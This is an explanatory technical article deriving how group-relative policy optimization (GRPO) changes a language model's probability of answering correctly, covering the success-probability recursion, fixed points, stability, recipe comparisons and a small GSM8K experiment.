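# How group-relative policy optimization raises a language model's probability of answering correctly: mathematical models

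## What does group-relative policy optimization do with right-or-wrong answers?

Group-relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a reinforcement-learning algorithm for training language models. The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced it in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on a 7-billion-parameter model for mathematics, and later used it to train the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. For each question, the trainer samples several answers from the model, scores them, and adjusts the model's parameters so that answers scoring above the group's average become more likely and those scoring below it become less likely. Often a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0. This simplifies the mathematics, because the distribution of scores for any one question then depends only on the model's probability of answering it correctly. Much of the effect of training on the model's performance on that question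 can therefore be described by an equation for that probability.

### Policies, verifiers and the policy gradient

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each position, it assigns a probability to every possible next token and draws one at random according to those probabilities. The probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities of the tokens drawn. So for each question, the model defines a probability distribution over answers. Reinforcement learning researchers call this distribution a policy and write it π(y|x), where x is the question and y is the answer.

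The marks come from a verifier. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, lists three kinds, which compare an answer with a known solution, run generated code against tests, or check a constraint such as a required format. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open family of language models, describes a typical verifier for mathematics, which cleans up the model's final answer, compares it with the reference answer using a computer-algebra library, and returns 1 if they agree and 0 otherwise.

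Nobody can differentiate a verifier, so the marks need some other route into the parameters. The policy gradient supplies it, in a form that goes back to Ronald Williams's REINFORCE algorithm of 1992. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, give a short derivation. Write p for the chance of a correct answer, which is the sum of π(y|x) over all correct answers y. The gradient of p is then the sum of the gradients of those probabilities. By ordinary calculus the gradient of π equals π times the gradient of log π, so the sum turns into an average over the model's own answers:

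∇p = average of R(y) · ∇ log π(y|x), where R(y) is the mark, 1 or 0.

A trainer can estimate an average by sampling, so it draws some answers and, for each one, takes a step that raises the answer's log-probability in proportion to a weight called the advantage. Davis and Recht stress how close this is to supervised fine-tuning. Here, though, the model generates its own training examples, and each example is weighted by its advantage.

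If the advantage is the raw mark, wrong answers have weight zero and the model learns only from correct ones. The trainer can subtract a constant from every mark without changing the expected step, because probabilities sum to one and so the gradients of log π average to zero over the model's answers. A well-chosen constant makes the estimate of that step less noisy and gives wrong answers a negative weight. But no constant helps a model that never answers correctly. Davis and Recht point out that this kind of fine-tuning cannot work if neither the model nor the engineer can produce a correct answer.

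### One training step with a group of eight

GRPO begins by sampling a group of G answers from the current model, which then counts as the "old" policy for the rest of the step. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 answers per question, and *GLM-5* (2026), a more recent technical report on a large model for reasoning and software work, used 32. Take G = 8, and suppose the verifier marks two answers correct and six wrong. (*DeepSeekMath* itself scored answers with a learned reward model, so the right-or-wrong case is a later simplification of the original setup.)

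GRPO then subtracts the group's mean reward, here 2/8 = 0.25, which leaves +0.75 for each correct answer and −0.25 for each wrong one. Subtracting the group mean was GRPO's main innovation. Its predecessor, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second network to predict the reward and subtracts that prediction instead. The second network is typically about as large as the model, and it is awkward to train when the only reward arrives at the last token. *DeepSeekMath* replaced this network with the average reward of answers that the trainer has to sample anyway.

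GRPO then divides by the group's standard deviation. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, give it in closed form for right-or-wrong marks: with k correct answers out of G, it is √(k(G−k))/G. For the group of eight that is √12/8 = 0.433, and the advantages become (own calculation):

- correct answers: 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73
- wrong answers: −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58

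The two positive weights and the six negative ones sum to zero. If six of the eight answers had been right, the sizes would swap, to +0.58 for each correct answer and −1.73 for each wrong one. The rarer outcome always gets the weight of larger magnitude. *DeepSeekMath* includes the division by the standard deviation but gives no reason for it. Mroueh connects it with the practice among PPO programmers of standardizing advantages, which they had found helps keep training stable.

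When a group's answers are all right or all wrong, their rewards have a standard deviation of zero, and computing the advantages would mean dividing zero by zero. Implementations set the advantages to zero by convention. *ExTra* (2026) states in a lemma that the reward-driven part of the loss then has no gradient, so only the KL penalty, if the recipe has one, still changes the model on that question.

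GRPO gives every token of an answer the answer's advantage and averages over the tokens, which divides each answer's contribution by its length. Each token of a long answer therefore counts for less than each token of a short one. *DeepSeekMath* again gives no reason for this choice. The PPO objective that the paper starts from has the same factor, so GRPO seems to have inherited it.

Clipping also comes from PPO, which uses it to stabilize training. A trainer often takes several gradient steps on one batch of answers, and by the second step the model differs from the one that generated them. GRPO corrects for this with the importance ratio r, a token's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the old one, and limits how much a change in r can increase the objective. The token's term in the objective is A times the smaller of r and 1+ε when the advantage A is positive,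 and A times the larger of r and 1−ε when A is negative. Suppose ε = 0.2 and a token had probability 0.30 under the old model. If the answer is correct, raising that probability above 0.36 doesn't increase the term any further, and if the answer is wrong, neither does lowering it below 0.24.

At the first gradient step after sampling, the ratio r equals 1 everywhere and the clip has no effect, so Bay and Yearick can leave it out of their analysis. *DeepSeekMath*, which introduced the algorithm, took a single step per batch, so the clip never took effect in its training run.

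The last term in the objective is a penalty based on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the trained model and a reference model, which is the average of log(π/π_ref) over the trained model's answers. The divergence is zero when the two models agree and grows as they differ more. The trainer subtracts β times this divergence from the objective; *DeepSeekMath* set β to 0.04. Earlier work had used such a penalty to stop a model from over-optimizing its reward model, which means finding answers that score well but aren't good. PPO trainers include the penalty in the reward, but GRPO puts it directly in the loss so that the advantage stays a simple comparison of scores.

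### What current recipes keep

All the recipes considered here keep the group mean, but some change or drop other parts of GRPO. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) shows what GRPO's inventors had changed by the end of 2025, and *Sparse but Critical* (2026) concisely describes DAPO, an influential variant from 2025.

| Recipe | Divides by standard deviation | Averages over tokens | Clipping | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
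| *DeepSeekMath* | yes | within each answer | same margin up and down | yes, β = 0.04 |
| DAPO, per *Sparse but Critical* | yes | across the whole group | wider margin upward | no |
| *DeepSeek-V3.2* | no | within each answer | same margin up and down | yes, weak or absent in some domains |
| *Olmo 3* | no | across the whole group | wider margin upward | no |
| *GLM-5*, reasoning | yes | within each answer | 0.2 down, 0.28 up | no |

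*Olmo 3* explains its choices most explicitly. Its developers dropped the standard deviation because it inflates the advantages of questions that are very easy or very hard, and they pooled the tokens to avoid a length bias. They also discard unanimous groups, as DAPO does, and sample replacements. *GLM-5* divides by the standard deviation in its reasoning stage but only subtracts the mean in its stage for long software and search tasks. Two later recipes also use the mean alone: *Aryabhata 2* (2026), on a model for science and mathematics exams, and *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026). According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek still uses GRPO to train specialist models for separate domains, but has replaced the final round of mixed reinforcement learning with distillation, in which one model learns from the specialists' output probabilities.

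Some of the mathematics of p depends on the KL penalty, but not every paper uses it. *GLM-5* drops it to speed up improvement, and *Aryabhata 2* drops it because a second model would not fit in memory on two GPUs. *DeepSeek-V3.2* keeps it, with a corrected estimator, but reports that a weak penalty or none can give better results in mathematics. In an ablation in *NebulaExp-8B* (2026), removing the penalty lowered the average benchmark score only slightly, from 60.24 to 60.07.

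Other experiments went badly without the KL penalty. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) trained models from scratch with a reward only at the end of each answer, and GRPO's error rose over training when the penalty was removed. That penalty kept the model close to the policy that had just written the answers, since there was no separate reference model. *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* (2026) instead removed the importance ratio and the clip, on an arithmetic puzzle called Countdown. Both runs collapsed within about 120 to 180 steps, and a strong enough KL term stabilized training. In another of the paper's tests, which used fresh answers for every step, the one penalty strength tried did not prevent a collapse around step 900. Training probably needs some limit on how far the model moves, and clipping is probably often enough when the starting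 model is already capable. A theory that assumes a fixed reference model still directly describes only some of today's training recipes.

Rewards are not always purely binary. *GLM-5* uses binary rewards throughout its reasoning stage, but *DeepSeek-V3.2* adds a length penalty and a reward for keeping to one language, and one of the Nemotron runs subtracts up to 0.25 from the reward for long failed responses. For code, *Olmo 3* tries both an all-or-nothing reward and the fraction of tests passed. Equations for p describe the binary cases exactly, but the others only to the extent that correctness dominates the reward.

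### One number per question

The success probability p of a question is the chance that one answer sampled from the current model gets the mark 1. Each mark is then a Bernoulli variable, equal to 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. Its mean is p and its variance is p(1−p), which peaks at 0.25 when p = ½ and is zero when the model is always right or always wrong. A group's mean and standard deviation estimate p and √(p(1−p)). For p = 0.25 the true standard deviation is 0.433, the same as in the group of eight. That match was fairly lucky, because only about 31 percent of groups of eight would contain exactly two correct answers (own calculation).

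Mroueh works with the true values, as if the group were very large. A correct answer then has advantage √((1−p)/p), and a wrong one has −√(p/(1−p)). If o = p/(1−p) is the odds, the ratio of right answers to wrong ones, these advantages are 1/√o and −√o. At p = 0.25 the odds are 1 to 3, which gives +1.73 and −0.58 again.

The logarithm of the odds, log(p/(1−p)), is the convenient scale here. It is −1.10 at p = 0.25, zero at 0.5, 2.20 at 0.9 and 4.60 at 0.99. Suppose an update multiplies the probability of every correct answer by one factor and that of every wrong answer by another. The odds are then multiplied by the ratio of the two factors, whatever p was before, so the update adds the logarithm of that ratio to the log-odds. The success recursion has this additive form. The same addition raises p by different amounts depending on where p starts. Adding 1 to the log-odds raises p from 0.50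 to 0.73, but from 0.95 only to 0.98 (own calculation).

To derive a recursion of this kind, Mroueh drops the clip and lets the policy be any distribution over answers, whether or not the network could represent it. Training then splits into a separate problem for each question, and each problem depends on the previous round only through p, the probability of a correct answer to that question. The recursion therefore tracks one number per question instead of billions of parameters, and anyone with the model can check that number by sampling answers and counting how many are correct. Davis and Recht arrive at p from the gradient, showing that several training algorithms, including GRPO, perform gradient ascent on an increasing function of p averaged over the questions.

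The drawback is that p doesn't describe the answers themselves. Two models can have the same p even if one always produces the same correct solution and the other finds twenty different solutions, or if one reasons soundly and the other guesses well.

The other omission is how training on one question affects the others. Real questions share one set of parameters, so a step taken for one can raise or lower the success probability of others. Davis and Recht admit that with many questions, the practical effect of choosing one function of p over another is hard to predict. The theory differs most from real training on questions the language model almost never solves. If each question is treated separately, reweighting the existing answers leaves a p of zero at zero. In a real run, p can rise because training on a related question taught the model something useful. The *GLM-5* developers deliberately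 kept problems that their previous model solved rarely or never, provided stronger models could solve them. Keeping the hardest of those helps only if the new model starts out better or learns from related problems.

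## How does one round of training change the odds of a correct answer?

Under idealized conditions, the effect of one round of GRPO is a short formula. Suppose the current model answers a question correctly with probability p, and the reference model does so with probability p_ref. After one round with a KL penalty of strength β,

new log-odds = log-odds of p_ref + 1/(β√(p(1−p))).

Mroueh derived this success recursion in March 2025. The revised paper, published at ICML in 2026, also compares versions of GRPO that process the marks differently.

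A round consists of one batch of sampled answers and the gradient steps the trainer takes on it. *Revisiting Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Mroueh, Dupuis and colleagues, 2026) notes that the model changes during these steps, but the advantages still use the mean and standard deviation of the old policy's rewards. The recursion describes the extreme case, where the trainer continues until the objective can't rise any further.

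Mroueh and colleagues also tested a variant that samples new answers at every step, but from a copy of the model that the trainer updates only every few steps. This variant did at least as well as ordinary GRPO, so slightly outdated statistics seem to do little harm.

### A contrast between right and wrong answers

Without clipping, the reward part of the objective is an average over the old policy's answers of the advantage times the ratio π/π_old. Multiplying by that ratio turns an average over the old policy's answers into an average over the new policy's. The reward part is therefore just the expected advantage of an answer from the new policy. With right-or-wrong marks the advantage has only two values, w₊ for a correct answer and −w₋ for a wrong one, so the trainer maximizes

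w₊ · (new chance of a correct answer) − w₋ · (new chance of a wrong answer) − β · KL(new policy ‖ reference).

Mroueh calls this a weighted contrastive loss. A contrastive loss raises the probability of one set of examples and lowers that of another, and here the model has written both sets itself. The weights are

w₊ = (1−p)/s and w₋ = p/s, where s = √(p(1−p) + ε).

The constant ε is a small stabilizer (10⁻⁵ in Mroueh's plots) that prevents division by zero when p is exactly 0 or 1, and it is unrelated to the clipping margin. For other values of p, s is practically the standard deviation of the marks, and the weights are practically √((1−p)/p) and √(p/(1−p)).

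When the probability p of a correct answer is 0.1, a correct answer has weight 3 and a wrong one has weight 1/3. At p = 0.9, a correct answer has weight 1/3 and a wrong one has weight 3. Mroueh interprets this to mean that a model learns mostly from its successes when it usually fails, and mostly from its mistakes when it usually succeeds.

That is true of individual answers, but the correct and wrong answers balance in total, as they did in the group of eight. At p = 0.1, there are nine wrong answers for every correct one.

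The asymmetry has no effect on the exact solution either, because the probabilities of a right and a wrong answer sum to one. If q is the new success probability, the reward part is 3q − (1−q)/3, or 3.33q − 0.33, at p = 0.1, and q/3 − 3(1−q), or 3.33q − 3, at p = 0.9. The two expressions differ only by a constant, so a given increase in q raises the reward part by the same amount in both cases (own calculation).

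### The best policy for one round

Mroueh next finds the policy that maximizes this objective, allowing any probability distribution over answers. For a single question, the problem is to choose probabilities π(y) that sum to one and maximize

Σ π(y)A(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π_ref(y)).

This is a standard problem in reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) solves it with a Lagrange multiplier λ, which enforces the condition that the probabilities sum to one. Setting the derivative with respect to π(y) to zero gives

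A(y) − β(log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + 1) + λ = 0.

Only A(y) and the log-ratio vary from one answer to another. The log-ratio must therefore equal A(y)/β plus a constant, which means that

π(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(A(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one.

A zero derivative does not guarantee a maximum, so *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) rewrites the objective to show that the solution above, π*, is one. For any policy π, the objective equals β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*). The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when π = π*, so π* is the only maximum.

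Since the advantage has two values, the exponential does too. The new policy's probability of each correct answer is the reference probability times exp(w₊/β)/Z, and its probability of each wrong answer is the reference probability times exp(−w₋/β)/Z. If p and p_ref are both 0.25, as in the first round of training, and β = 2, the two factors are 2.06 and 0.65 (own calculation). Any correct solution that the reference model produced 1 percent of the time now appears about 2 percent of the time.

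In principle Z is a sum over every possible answer, which nobody could compute. With two reward values it reduces to

Z = p_ref · exp(w₊/β) + (1−p_ref) · exp(−w₋/β).

*On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) gives the same expression for any pair of reward values when the penalty keeps the model close to the policy that generated the answers. A trainer can therefore estimate the normalizer from a measured success rate.

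### From answers to odds

The success probability is the sum of the new policy's probabilities over all correct answers. They all have the same factor, so the sum is easy:

q = p_ref · exp(w₊/β) / Z and 1−q = (1−p_ref) · exp(−w₋/β) / Z.

Dividing the first equation by the second removes Z:

q/(1−q) = p_ref/(1−p_ref) · exp((w₊ + w₋)/β).

The two weights add up to 1/s, because their numerators 1−p and p sum to one. Taking logarithms gives the recursion with its stabilizer included:

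new log-odds = log-odds of p_ref + 1/(β√(p(1−p) + ε)).

In the example, a probability of 0.25 has log-odds of −1.10. Adding the term 1.15 gives new log-odds of about 0.06, or q = 0.51, which agrees with multiplying 0.25 by 2.06.

The added term is smallest at p = ½, where it equals 2/β. It grows symmetrically as p approaches 0 or 1, reaching 3.33/β at p = 0.1 or 0.9 and about 10/β at p = 0.01 or 0.99 (own calculation). The stabilizer limits it to about 316/β when ε = 10⁻⁵. The term is always positive, so every exact round raises the success probability above p_ref, provided p_ref is neither 0 nor 1.

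However, a round can end at or below p, the value it started from, because the formula adds its term to the log-odds of the reference model rather than those of the current one. In effect, each round starts again from the reference model, and the previous round affects the result only through p, which determines the size of the added term.

### Why dividing by the standard deviation makes training iterative

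With mean-only normalization, the advantages are 1−p for a correct answer and −p for a wrong one. They differ by exactly 1 whatever p is, so the same derivation gives

new log-odds = log-odds of p_ref + 1/β.

The result no longer depends on the previous round's p, so the first round reaches the final value, and the second round repeats the same optimization and gives the same value (own calculation).

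This agrees with a result in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, which Vojnovic and Yun (2025) derived by finding the policies that GRPO would leave unchanged. With mean-only normalization and an ordinary KL penalty, these policies have the same form as the solution in reinforcement learning from human feedback, the older method of training on a learned reward model. That form is the reference policy times exp(r/β), divided by a normalizer, where r is the reward. If correct answers get a reward of 1 and wrong answers get 0, this multiplies the reference policy's odds of a correct answer by exp(1/β).

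The next table follows both recursions for four rounds with β = 2, from two different reference models (own calculation).

| Success probability | Standard GRPO, p_ref = 0.25 | Mean-only, p_ref = 0.25 | Standard GRPO, p_ref = 0.02 | Mean-only, p_ref = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| After round 1 | 0.514 | 0.355 | 0.421 | 0.033 |
| After round 2 | 0.475 | 0.355 | 0.053 | 0.033 |
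| After round 3 | 0.476 | 0.355 | 0.159 | 0.033 |
| After round 4 | 0.476 | 0.355 | 0.074 | 0.033 |

Subtracting the mean doesn't change any of these numbers, because it shifts the advantages of all answers to a question by the same amount and the normalizer Z cancels that shift. Its only benefit is a less noisy gradient. Dividing by the standard deviation s changes the gap between the advantages of correct and incorrect answers from 1 to 1/s. That gap depends on p, so when a round changes p, it also changes the objective for the next round.

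Vojnovic and Yun note that dividing the rewards by their standard deviation σ has the same effect as leaving them unscaled and changing the penalty strength from β to βσ. When a model is nearly always right or nearly always wrong, σ is small, so the effective penalty is weak.

This explains the swings in the column that starts at 0.02. In the first round, σ is 0.14, the effective penalty is 0.28, and p jumps to 0.42. At that p, σ is close to its maximum of ½ and the effective penalty is close to 1. The second round starts again from the reference model with this stronger penalty, so p reaches only 0.05. Whether such swings die out depends on β and p_ref, and the analysis of fixed points covers the conditions.

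Comparing the two methods at the same β is not quite fair, because σ never exceeds ½ and standard GRPO therefore always adds at least twice as much to the log-odds as the mean-only version. Some of its apparent advantage in the table comes from a weaker penalty, which a trainer could also get by lowering β in the mean-only version. But no single β can reproduce the dependence on p, because σ differs from question to question.

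*Restoring the Sweet Spot* (2026) measures this difference by the KL divergence between the exact optimum and the starting policy. With standardized rewards, the divergence is about 1/(2β²), whatever the value of p. With raw marks, it is about p(1−p)/(2β²), which is about fifty times smaller at p = 0.02. Both are leading terms of an expansion in 1/β, so they are reliable only when the penalty is strong.

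### What the derivation assumes

The strongest assumption is that every round maximizes the objective exactly. With β = 0.04, as in *DeepSeekMath*, and p = p_ref = 0.25, the added term is 57.7, and a single exact round would reduce the chance of a wrong answer to about 2.5 × 10⁻²⁵. Mean-only normalization would reduce it to about 4 × 10⁻¹¹ (own calculation). Real models improve over many steps, so with such a weak penalty the recursion can't accurately describe any one step.

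Vojnovic and Yun note that at β = 0.04, the default they cite for a popular training library, the final policy after a long run may depend mostly on the reward and little on the reference model.

Predicting whether the success probability rises requires weaker assumptions than predicting by how much. For large groups, Vojnovic and Yun write the reward part of the objective as (q − p)/σ, so any update that makes this part positive raises the success probability, even if it is far from optimal. The KL penalty can still outweigh the reward part, as it does in the second round when training starts from 0.02. Mroueh and colleagues prove a lower bound on the improvement for any rewards between 0 and 1. The bound becomes useless as σ approaches zero, which is one reason they propose leaving groups whose answers all receive the same reward out of the loss.

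Mroueh names the missing clip as the main limitation of the analysis. Suppose the clip applies to the probability of a whole answer, with a margin of 0.2, and the old policy has p = 0.25. Correct answers stop adding to the objective once their total probability reaches 1.2 × 0.25 = 0.30, and wrong answers stop once theirs falls to 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.60. Raising p above 0.40 therefore doesn't increase the objective any further in that round, whereas the recursion with β = 2 gives p = 0.51 (own calculation). The true limit is looser because actual GRPO clips each token separately, and small changes to many tokens can add up to a large change in the probability of a long answer.

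The derivation also assumes an infinitely large group. For mean-only normalization, Vojnovic and Yun show that a group of size G multiplies the expected reward part by 1 − 1/G, so with eight answers the added term would be 0.875/β instead of 1/β (own calculation). The correction is more complicated when rewards are also divided by an estimated standard deviation, because the estimate varies from group to group and is zero when every answer in a group gets the same reward.

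Two further assumptions are that the policy can be any distribution over answers and that training on one question doesn't affect the answers to others. A network with shared parameters satisfies neither, and it may be unable to raise the probabilities of all correct answers to a question by the same factor. These assumptions are probably the hardest to replace with realistic ones, because the replacement would have to describe how the network generalizes.

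The form of the penalty also matters. The derivation uses the exact KL divergence, but the original GRPO uses an estimate. For each sampled answer, it computes u − log u − 1, where u = π_ref/π. If the answers come from the current policy, the average of this quantity is the KL divergence. However, the trainer holds the sampled answers fixed when it differentiates the formula. Vojnovic and Yun show that right after sampling, this gives the gradient of the reversed divergence, KL(π_ref ‖ π).

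With the reversed divergence, GRPO converges to a policy that multiplies an answer's reference probability by 1/(1 − A/β) instead of by a factor proportional to exp(A/β). When the penalty is strong, the two factors are nearly equal, since both are close to 1 + A/β, but when it is weak they differ greatly (own calculation). Multiplying each term of the estimate by the importance ratio restores the ordinary KL divergence, and therefore the exponential form that the recursion depends on.

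Finally, the derivation requires the KL penalty to stay outside the normalization. Some trainers subtract the penalty from each answer's reward before standardizing. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) shows that the standard deviation then depends on β and on how the penalty varies between right and wrong answers. The objective no longer separates into a reward part and a KL part, so the derivation fails at its first step. The original GRPO avoids this problem by putting the penalty in the loss.

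## Where does the success probability settle, and do measured runs settle there?

If a trainer repeats the rounds for long enough, the success probability may reach a value that the next round leaves unchanged. Such a value is a fixed point of the recursion. Call it p*. It satisfies

log-odds of p* = log-odds of p_ref + 1/(β√(p*(1−p*) + ε)).

The last term is positive, so the log-odds of p* exceed those of p_ref. Log-odds rise with probability, so p* > p_ref.

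Those two sentences prove Mroueh's amplification theorem, which applies whenever p_ref is strictly between 0 and 1. The theorem holds for every penalty strength β > 0, a point Mroueh credits to Omar El Mansouri.

The theorem doesn't establish how large the gain is. The added term is never much smaller than 2/β, which is large when β = 0.1 and tiny when β = 100. With β = 100, the success probability on a question with p_ref = 0.5 would settle at about 0.505 (own calculation). Mean-only normalization also ends above the reference, so amplification doesn't require dividing by the standard deviation.

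*f-GRPO & Beyond* (Haldar, Mei and colleagues, 2026) extends the result to rewards of any kind. It shows that under unclipped GRPO with very large groups, the average reward exceeds the reference model's after every exact round, even if the sequence never settles, but the success probability can still fall from one round to the next.

### When a fixed point exists

The proof that a fixed point exists depends on the stabilizer ε being above 0. The recursion is then a continuous function that maps every p from 0 to 1 to a number in the same range. Its value is above 0 at p = 0 and below 1 at p = 1, so its graph starts above the diagonal and ends below it. The graph must therefore cross the diagonal, and the crossing is a fixed point.

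The argument fails when ε = 0, because the added term is infinite at p = 0 and p = 1, so the function is undefined there. The function can then map every p strictly between 0 and 1 to a higher value, as it does when p_ref = 0.2 and β = 0.5 (own calculation). In that case the sequence rises towards 1, and there is no fixed point below 1.

A bit of algebra shows when this happens. Move the added term to the other side, so that a fixed point has to satisfy

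log-odds of p − 1/(β√(p(1−p))) = log-odds of p_ref.

The left side falls without limit as p approaches 0 and as p approaches 1, where 1/√(1−p) eventually outgrows the logarithm of 1/(1−p). In between, it has a single peak of height 2·arcsinh(β) − 2√(1+β²)/β. The equation has two solutions, one on each side of the peak, if the log-odds of p_ref are below that height, and none if they are above it (own calculation).

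Adding a small ε back creates one more fixed point extremely close to 1, where ε caps the added term. With ε = 10⁻⁵, β = 1 and p_ref = 0.2, the probability of a wrong answer at this fixed point is around 10⁻¹³⁷, so p* is effectively 1 (own calculation).

A question can therefore have three fixed points or only the one near 1. Using a different analysis, Vojnovic and Yun also give an example in which GRPO with an ordinary KL penalty may have more than one stationary policy.

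### Which fixed points attract the sequence

Suppose p differs from a fixed point by a small amount d. After the next round it differs by about m·d, where m is the slope of the recursion at that point. The difference shrinks if m is between −1 and 1 and grows otherwise.

To find m, first differentiate the added term with respect to p, which gives (2p−1)/(2β(p(1−p)+ε)^(3/2)). Converting a small change in log-odds into a change in probability multiplies it by q(1−q), where q is the new success probability. At a fixed point q and p are equal, so

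m = p*(1−p*)(2p*−1) / (2β(p*(1−p*)+ε)^(3/2)).

When ε is much smaller than p*(1−p*), this simplifies to (2p*−1)/(2β√(p*(1−p*))), and the condition for local stability is

|2p*−1| / (2β√(p*(1−p*))) < 1.

The sign of the slope determines whether the sequence alternates around the fixed point. Below p = ½ the slope is negative, because a higher p means a larger standard deviation and a smaller added term. A value above the fixed point is therefore followed by one below it, and vice versa. Above p = ½ the slope is positive, so the sequence approaches or leaves the fixed point without changing sides.

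Solving the condition for p* shows that a fixed point is stable if it lies within β/(2√(1+β²)) of ½. The table gives this range for several penalty strengths, and the highest p_ref for which a fixed point exists well below 1 (own calculation).

| β | Range in which a fixed point is stable | Highest p_ref with a fixed point well short of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.450 to 0.550 | 0.0000000023 |
| 0.5 | 0.276 to 0.724 | 0.029 |
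| 1 | 0.146 to 0.854 | 0.256 |
| 2 | 0.053 to 0.947 | 0.657 |
| 5 | 0.010 to 0.990 | 0.930 |

The fixed point near 1 is outside all of these ranges but is still stable. There, p(1−p) is far smaller than ε, so the simplified condition doesn't apply, and the full formula gives a slope of almost zero.

Mroueh's stability theorem is local. If the slope condition holds at p*, the sequence converges to p* from any starting point close enough to it. The theorem doesn't specify how close the start must be, and training starts at p_ref, which may be far away. The condition also has to hold separately for each question, so with a single β the success probability can settle on some questions and oscillate on others.

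### Three runs of the recursion

The next table follows the recursion for three combinations of p_ref and β, with ε = 10⁻⁵ (own calculation).

| Success probability | p_ref = 0.2, β = 1 | p_ref = 0.2, β = 0.5 | p_ref = 0.001, β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.0010 |
| After round 1 | 0.753 | 0.974 | 0.352 |
| After round 2 | 0.717 | 0.99999 | 0.0015 |
| After round 3 | 0.697 | 1.000 | 0.143 |
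| After round 4 | 0.688 | 1.000 | 0.0018 |
| After round 5 | 0.684 | 1.000 | 0.103 |
| Long run | 0.681 | 1.000 | 0.0023 and 0.059 in turn |

In the first run, the success probability overshoots and then comes down to 0.681. The recursion's slope at that point is 0.39, so each round near it removes about 61 percent of the remaining distance. The limit depends on the starting point, because the same recursion also has an unstable fixed point near 0.935, with a slope of 1.76, and a stable one close to 1. With the same reference model, whose success probability is 0.2, a run that started from a checkpoint already succeeding 95 percent of the time would end up near 1 instead of 0.681.

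In the second run, halving β removes both lower fixed points, and the sequence again converges, reaching 1 within three rounds. At this β, the penalty effectively no longer limits the success rate. It still affects which correct answers the model gives, because they all keep their relative probabilities from the reference model.

The third run never converges. Its only fixed point below ½ is at 0.0086, where the slope is −1.06, so any small deviation changes sign and grows slightly each round. The success probability approaches a cycle that alternates between 0.0023 and 0.059, although Mroueh, who plots this case, calls it divergent. The final model's success probability would be about 25 times as high if training stopped after an odd round rather than an even one. Both values exceed p_ref, as the guarantee from Haldar and colleagues requires.

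In the earlier comparison with mean-only normalization, the swings in the success probability from p_ref = 0.02 with β = 2 die out. The fixed point is 0.098 and the slope there is −0.67, so each swing is about two-thirds the size of the one before (own calculation).

Exact rounds can also leave a harder question with a higher success probability than an easier one. With β = 1, a question with p_ref = 0.2 settles at 0.68, but one with p_ref = 0.01 goes to 1. The harder question starts with such a small standard deviation that the first round raises its success probability to 0.996, which is above the unstable fixed point, so later rounds move it toward 1 (own calculation).

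Real training would probably not show this, because gradient descent doesn't jump to the optimum of each round. Suppose each round covers only a fraction a of the distance between the current p and the value that the recursion gives. The fixed points stay where they are, since the distance there is zero, but the slope changes from m to 1 − a(1−m). In the third run, the fixed point becomes stable once a falls below about 0.97. With small steps, the question with p_ref = 0.01 would climb gradually and stop at its lowest fixed point, near 0.15, so it would no longer overtake the easier question (own calculation). The cycle and the strange ordering seem to result from assuming exact maximization, whereas the locations of the fixed points don't depend on that assumption.

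### A version that always improves

Haldar and colleagues propose f-GRPO, an algorithm with a stronger guarantee than GRPO's. It treats answers that score above the group's average as samples from one distribution and the rest as samples from another, and trains the model by estimating an f-divergence between the two. An f-divergence measures how far apart two distributions are; the KL divergence is one example. Haldar and colleagues prove that, for suitable versions of the objective, the average reward rises in every exact round and converges to the maximum possible reward.

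In the idealized f-GRPO solution, the new policy gives probability only to answers that scored above the previous policy's average. When answers are marked only right or wrong, these are the correct answers, so the success probability goes to 1 in a single round from any p strictly between 0 and 1 (own calculation). GRPO has a weaker guarantee because a strong enough penalty can hold its success probability at an intermediate value, which can't happen in idealized f-GRPO. Haldar and colleagues report that f-GRPO improved on GRPO in mathematical reasoning, but real training uses finite groups and gradient steps, so it is far from the one-round solution.

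### When training only approximates the recursion

A trained network never matches the exact solution of a round. Mroueh handles this with a theorem about accumulated error. The theorem uses the total variation distance between two policies, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same set of answers.

Suppose round n adds at most δₙ to the distance between the trained policy and the ideal one. Both start from the reference model, so the distance after n rounds is at most δ₁ + … + δₙ. If this sum approaches δ* < 1 and the ideal policy's success probability converges to the fixed point p*, then the trained policy's success probability ends up within 2δ* of p*. If δ* is zero, that probability converges to p* too.

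The proof uses the fact that a policy's success probability is the probability it assigns to the set of correct answers. The probabilities two policies assign to this set can't differ by more than the policies' total variation distance. By this argument, the factor of 2 is unnecessary and the limit could be δ* (own calculation).

The theorem's main weakness is its assumption that the extra errors from each round have a finite sum. This requires the extra error per round to shrink towards zero, but a trainer who samples a fixed number of answers and takes a fixed number of gradient steps has no obvious reason to expect that. The assumption also excludes cases where the recursion magnifies earlier errors, as it would near an unstable fixed point, where a slope of 1.76 turns an error of 0.01 into one of 0.0176 in the next round. If δ* is one half or more, the margin of 2δ* is at least 1 and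 doesn't rule out any success probability. The theorem is useful mainly for showing that small errors cause small deviations, but it doesn't establish whether the errors in a real run are small.

### The GSM8K experiment

Mroueh tested the theory on Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small open model with half a billion parameters, and GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math word problems. The model trained for one epoch, meaning one pass through the training questions. The settings were:

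- 16 answers per question
- penalty strength β = 0.1
- ten gradient steps on each batch of answers
- a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶
- a context length of 200 tokens
- a sampling temperature of 0.1, which makes the model choose its most probable token nearly every time

Mroueh then measured success on the 1,319 test questions, sampling 50 answers to each. The average success rate rose from 21 percent to 37.5 percent.

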